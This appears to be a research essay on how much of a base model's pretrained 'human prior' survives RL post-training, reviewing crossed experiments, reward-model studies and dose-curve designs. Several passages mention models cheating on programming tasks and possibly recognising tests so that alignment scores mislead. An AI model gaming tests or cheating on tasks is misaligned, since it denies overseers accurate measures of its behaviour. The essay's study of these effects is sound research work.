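Take two base models, A and B, and two RL recipes, which makes four finished models. Let y be each model's score, m the average of all four, b the average for one base over both recipes, and r the average for one recipe over both bases. The analysis of variance splits the variation like this:

$$S_{\text{base}} = 2\sum_i (b_i - m)^2, \qquad S_{\text{recipe}} = 2\sum_j (r_j - m)^2, \qquad S_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i,j} (y_{ij} - m)^2$$

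The factor of 2 appears because each average covers two models. The interaction is what remains of the total after subtracting the other two. The scores below are invented.

| Recipes tried | Base A | Base B | Base | Recipe | Interaction | Base's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar ones | 60, 62 | 40, 42 | 400 | 4 | 0 | 99% |
| Two very different ones | 60, 20 | 40, 0 | 400 | 1,600 | 0 | 20% |
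| One that changes only base B | 60, 60 | 60, 20 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 33% |

In the top row, the overall average is 51 and the two bases average 61 and 41. Each is 10 points from 51, so the variation due to the base is 2 × (100 + 100) = 400. The recipes average 50 and 52, so the variation due to the recipe is 4. In the middle row, the recipes average 50 and 10, and the variation due to the recipe is 1,600.

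The bases differ by 20 points under every recipe in both rows. The base's share falls from 99% to 20% only because the second pair of recipes differ more. A researcher who tries two mild recipes will therefore conclude that pretraining decides nearly everything, while one who includes an extreme recipe will conclude the opposite. As with Lewontin's plants, the share depends on the range of conditions tried. It is more informative to report the differences themselves, which are 20 points between the bases and either 2 or 40 between the recipes.

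In the bottom row, the gap between the bases is zero under one recipe and 40 points under the other, so the average gap of 20 doesn't describe either case. The second recipe works on base B but not on base A. This is the most useful finding in the table for anyone choosing a base model, and the 33% share doesn't show it.

A crossed experiment also can't detect a loss that all the models share. Suppose A and B scored 90 and 70 before any RL. In the top row, both would then have lost about 30 points under either recipe, yet the base still accounts for 99% of the variation. Researchers should therefore also test the base models without RL, which adds a zero dose of RL to the crossed design.

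Combining the two designs would also test the ratio argument directly. A developer could save copies of a model after 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and give each copy 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps of the same RL. Three of the nine models would have the same ratio of steps to tokens. If those three retained the human prior about equally, and models with other ratios did not, the ratio would be a useful measure. Bansal and colleagues have already taken copies from different points in pretraining and trained them in several ways, but they measured reasoning, not values.

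### Swapping fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a crossed experiment with supervised fine-tuning and no RL. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model has the bias found in people.

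To see which factor mattered more, they grouped the models once by base and once by dataset, and measured how tight the groups were with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for meaningless ones. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base, 0.028 by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly mattered more than the dataset here, though 0.104 is still a loose grouping.

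The crossed design showed that fine-tuning brought out one of the biases, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, but that its direction depended on the base. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning, while the finished versions released by their developers scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above it. Comparing each model only with its own base would have suggested that fine-tuning created the bias.

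OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the base model's influence here includes its architecture as well as its pretraining text. Some biases also varied with the seed, from almost absent in one run to strong in another. But the pattern reappeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned on two common datasets.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Throughout post-training, they asked four base models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify each free-form answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, and the change was nearly complete after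 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets lean the same way. In the samples that Bhatia and colleagues took, 72% of WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca examples were supportive.

These two results are compatible. Bhatia and colleagues chose two datasets for their contrasting content, and Itzhak and colleagues chose base models whose finished versions had opposite biases. Each group found a large effect from something it had selected for contrast, as we would expect from the variance example. The studies also measured different outcomes, and opinions on immigration may well be easier to change than habits of reasoning.

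Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. One of their three methods, PPO, is RL, because the model writes answers and a reward model scores them. The other two, DPO and SimPO, learn from stored pairs without rollouts. With a standard preference dataset, PPO raised the supportive share by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, though the change on climate change seems larger than that. They attribute the small size of most changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style, not opinion.

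To test this, they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO now increased the 3-billion-weight Llama's support for immigration by 53 points when they marked the supportive answers as preferred. PPO changed it by 0 points when they marked the supportive answers as preferred and by −2 when they marked the opposing ones. Lowering PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model allowed larger changes. The same preferences can therefore change a model's stance greatly or hardly at all, depending on the method and the size of that penalty.

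### The base model inside the scorer

The reward model that scores answers in RLHF is itself a product of pretraining, because developers build it from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the original language model in ten leading reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared the ranks of words about personal achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". In the 27 versions of the prompt that asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationships higher. The pattern was reversed in the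 other 27 versions, which asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. An earlier study compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models have the same tendencies before any preference training.

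Christian and colleagues then tested how the gap between two bases changes with the amount of reward-model training. They trained reward models from a 2-billion-weight Gemma and a 3-billion-weight Llama, using identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, more data reduced the final gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The result depended on which bases they compared, since a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs.

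This experiment trains a scorer with supervised learning and does no RL on a language model, so it doesn't show how much of a base model survives RL. It does complicate the ratio in another way, because a developer who builds both the language model and its reward model from Llama lets Llama's pretraining influence both the starting point and the rewards. The amount of RL would then partly measure how strongly one product of pretraining trained another. RL with automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, doesn't have this problem.

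The earlier study also reported that the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for 27% of the variation in how the ten reward models ranked tokens. That share would probably have been higher if the models' developers had used more similar preference data, even with Gemma and Llama unchanged.

### Studies that used RL

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, came closest to a crossed experiment with RL. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two methods (PPO and DPO), and tested copies saved during training. The developers of both starting models had already post-trained them, so neither was a base model.

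The test came from research on politeness. For example, someone asks a friend what they thought of a cake. The model is told that the friend would give it one star out of five, and it chooses the friend's reply from eight phrases such as "not amazing". From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how the model weighs honest information against kindness. This balance changed most in the first quarter of training. Throughout training, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did. The choice of dataset shifted both models but did not make them converge.

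One of their estimates, which measures how far a speaker wants to appear informative (1) or kind (0), behaved differently. Under DPO, the Qwen models ended close to 1 while the Llama models stayed more balanced. Under PPO, all four versions ended near 0.7. PPO therefore largely erased the difference between the starting models on this estimate, although it left other differences. Murthy and colleagues used a single reward model, trained partly on both datasets, for all the PPO runs, which may have made the four versions more alike.

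OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, another on as many about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same supervised fine-tuning and the same RL on reasoning tasks (mathematics, code and question answering), with no safety training. The idea came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which found that such documents change a model's behaviour and that later post-training weakens the effect without removing it.

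On multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems, the three versions kept the expected order. In realistic conversations, the versions trained on documents about good AI and about bad AI scored about the same on most tests. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that were impossible without cheating, all three had statistically indistinguishable average scores. More RL made a larger difference than the documents did, and it raised alignment scores on nearly all the conversation tests.

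This is the most realistic of the experiments, but the three versions differed very little before RL. The extra documents came to about 340 million tokens. If the model's pretraining corpus was as large as DeepSeek-V3's, they added 0.002% to it. Llama and Gemma differ far more than these three versions did, so a crossed experiment with those two would presumably show a larger effect of the base model.

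Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares only two doses of RL, none and the amount used in the released models. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning alone to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. Scores were very similar on tests of refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other companies' models or future Geminis.

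Readers of the post asked how the pretrained models would have scored without any fine-tuning. That score matters because measuring retention requires a comparison with the base model. Another reader suggested that the company's safety RL may be weak. RL may also have influenced the fine-tuned models indirectly. In a follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the Google DeepMind team explains that the fine-tuning data include rollouts. If the models that wrote them had already been through RL, a model that imitates them can pick up what RL taught, including how to cheat.

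| Study | What the researchers varied | Training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | 2 bases, 2 datasets | Supervised fine-tuning | Biases follow the base more than the data |
| Bhatia and colleagues | 4 bases, 2 datasets, 3 preference methods | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL (PPO) or stored pairs | Fine-tuning data set most opinions |
| Christian and colleagues | 2 bases, 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs | Supervised training of reward models | Gap between bases narrows with more data |
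| Murthy and colleagues | 2 starting models, 2 datasets, 2 methods | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL (PPO) or stored pairs | Most differences between starting models persist |
| OpenAI | 3 versions of one base, amount of RL | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | Differences persist on multiple-choice tests only |
| Google DeepMind | With and without the later stages | Supervised fine-tuning against full post-training | Safety scores almost the same |

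### What post-training leaves in place

All of these studies measure what models write, but Marks and colleagues also gather evidence from inside the network. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features, each often matching a recognisable concept such as sarcasm or secrecy. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works well on the post-trained version, which suggests that the post-trained model still uses the base model's concepts.

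The characters also seem to carry over from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in a network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people. In GPT-4o models that became broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, the feature that most strongly controlled the malice was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters.

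This evidence has an important gap, which Marks and colleagues call a streetlight effect. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If RL builds something with no human counterpart, researchers may not recognise it, and the inherited features will seem to be the only ones. To check for this, researchers could run a dose experiment in which they train an autoencoder on the base model, apply it to copies with increasing amounts of RL, and see whether the activity it fails to explain keeps growing.

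Shared concepts also don't imply shared values, since a swindler needs the concept of honesty as much as an accountant does. A coin-flip test gives better evidence about dispositions. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide the model's task, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for a program to poison a city's water. The message ends just before the result, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

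They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks that Claude tends to prefer and tasks it tends to avoid, swapping heads and tails. The post-trained model consistently gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model stayed around 50%. The coin flip is in the user's message, where accurate text prediction would give each side about 50%, so post-training had changed the model's predictions for more than the Assistant's replies. The experiment doesn't separate RL from the other parts of post-training, but it would be easy to repeat on copies of the model trained with increasing amounts of RL.

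In another test, the base model's behaviour seems intact. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Retention can therefore look nearly complete in one test and poor in another, although these two tests used different Claude models.

### Measuring the human prior

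To plot a dose curve, researchers must choose what to measure, and "human prior" can mean several things: the model's repertoire of concepts and characters, which its internal features reflect; the character it plays by default; and how closely that character resembles real people. Any of these could survive while another disappears.

Divergence from the base model is easy to measure, but a large divergence may only mean that RL selected a different human character. OpenAI's models mostly scored better on alignment tests after more RL, but people sometimes lie and blackmail, so the better scores could reflect a move away from the human prior. Alignment scores are worth plotting against the amount of RL, but they don't measure how far a model is from the human prior.

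The tests by Itzhak and colleagues and by Murthy and colleagues are more useful here because they have a human reference point. Positive bias scores correspond to known human errors, so OLMo's −0.32 is less humanlike than T5's 0.50, though it isn't obviously worse. In the politeness study, the models under PPO converged near 0.7 on an estimate where people scored 0.49 when trying to be informative, 0.37 when trying to be kind, and 0.36 when trying to be both. By this measure, the models put more weight on seeming informative than people did under any of the instructions. This kind of comparison covers only a small part of human values, but its result can be interpreted without reference to compute.

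Questionnaires are the easiest measure to run and probably the least reliable. A base model may pick options almost at random because its prompt doesn't specify who is answering. Random answers to Itzhak's tests would score about 0, the same as someone without the bias. At dose zero, the researchers might therefore mistake the lack of a coherent respondent for a lack of bias. Bhatia and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding "Response:" after each question for base models, but that doesn't specify who is responding either.

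The opposite problem appears after training, when the model can recognise the expected answer. OpenAI's multiple-choice questions described fictional AI systems choosing between a good and a bad action, much like the documents that two of the models had read. The documents affected the models' answers but had little consistent effect on their behaviour in conversations or as agents. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they would have reported that the prior survived RL. They also suggest that such documents may make a model better at noticing tests, so a good score could reflect the model recognising the test.

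Free-form answers and observed actions are better, though they need a judge. Two members of Bhatia's group checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. A judge's errors don't distort a curve much if they stay the same at every dose. They distort it more if RL changes the model's style in ways that lead the judge to misclassify answers, for example by making them longer or more confident. So researchers should repeat the human check on copies with a lot of RL, as well as on the first ones.

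### From light training to RL at pretraining scale

Christian and colleagues used at most 106,000 preference pairs in their own runs, and Murthy and colleagues went through their preference data once. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had little RL by current standards, learned from 5.3 million scored outputs, 50 times the number of pairs in Christian's largest run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used setups closer to real products, but neither reports what share of the compute went to RL.

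Light training could mislead in either direction. The gaps in both Christian's and Murthy's studies narrowed early and then levelled off, which might mean that part of the base's influence is permanent, or that the models had little left to learn from the training data. Once a model ranks nearly all the pairs correctly, further passes over the same data change little. New tasks, or a reference model that the developer keeps updating, could narrow the gap further.

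Experiments can also miss small effects. Suppose a light RL run lowers honesty by 3 points on a test with a 4-point margin of error. The researchers would report no detectable change. If the loss grew in proportion to the dose, 20 times as much RL would lower honesty by 60 points. Nobody knows whether it would grow that way, but a null result from a small run can't rule it out. For such a result to be useful, researchers should report how large a loss they could have missed and how far developers already exceed the largest dose tested.

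Cursor could run a better experiment with Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, which share a pretrained model. Giving both models and their common base the same tests of values would produce three points on a dose curve, including Composer 1.5, whose post-training used more compute than its pretraining. The recipe may also have changed between the two versions, so the experiment might not isolate the effect of dose, but it would take few resources.

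### More RL as an ordered scale

Part of the ratio argument holds in a dose experiment, where copies of one base model receive different amounts of RL under the same recipe. Every copy has had the same amount of pretraining, so dividing by it only rescales the axis. The choice of unit also matters less, because steps, GPU-hours and tokens all increase during a run and therefore put the copies in the same order, though with different spacing. "More RL leaves less of the human prior" then means specifically that the curve falls as the dose rises.

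The point where RL overtakes pretraining is one position on that axis, and it depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for R1-Zero. Researchers could mark this point on the plot for each unit and check whether the curve bends at any of them. The ratio alone gives no reason to expect a bend at these points.

The curve may not fall steadily. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI became more aligned early in RL and less aligned later. Testing only at the start and end of that run would not have shown this reversal.
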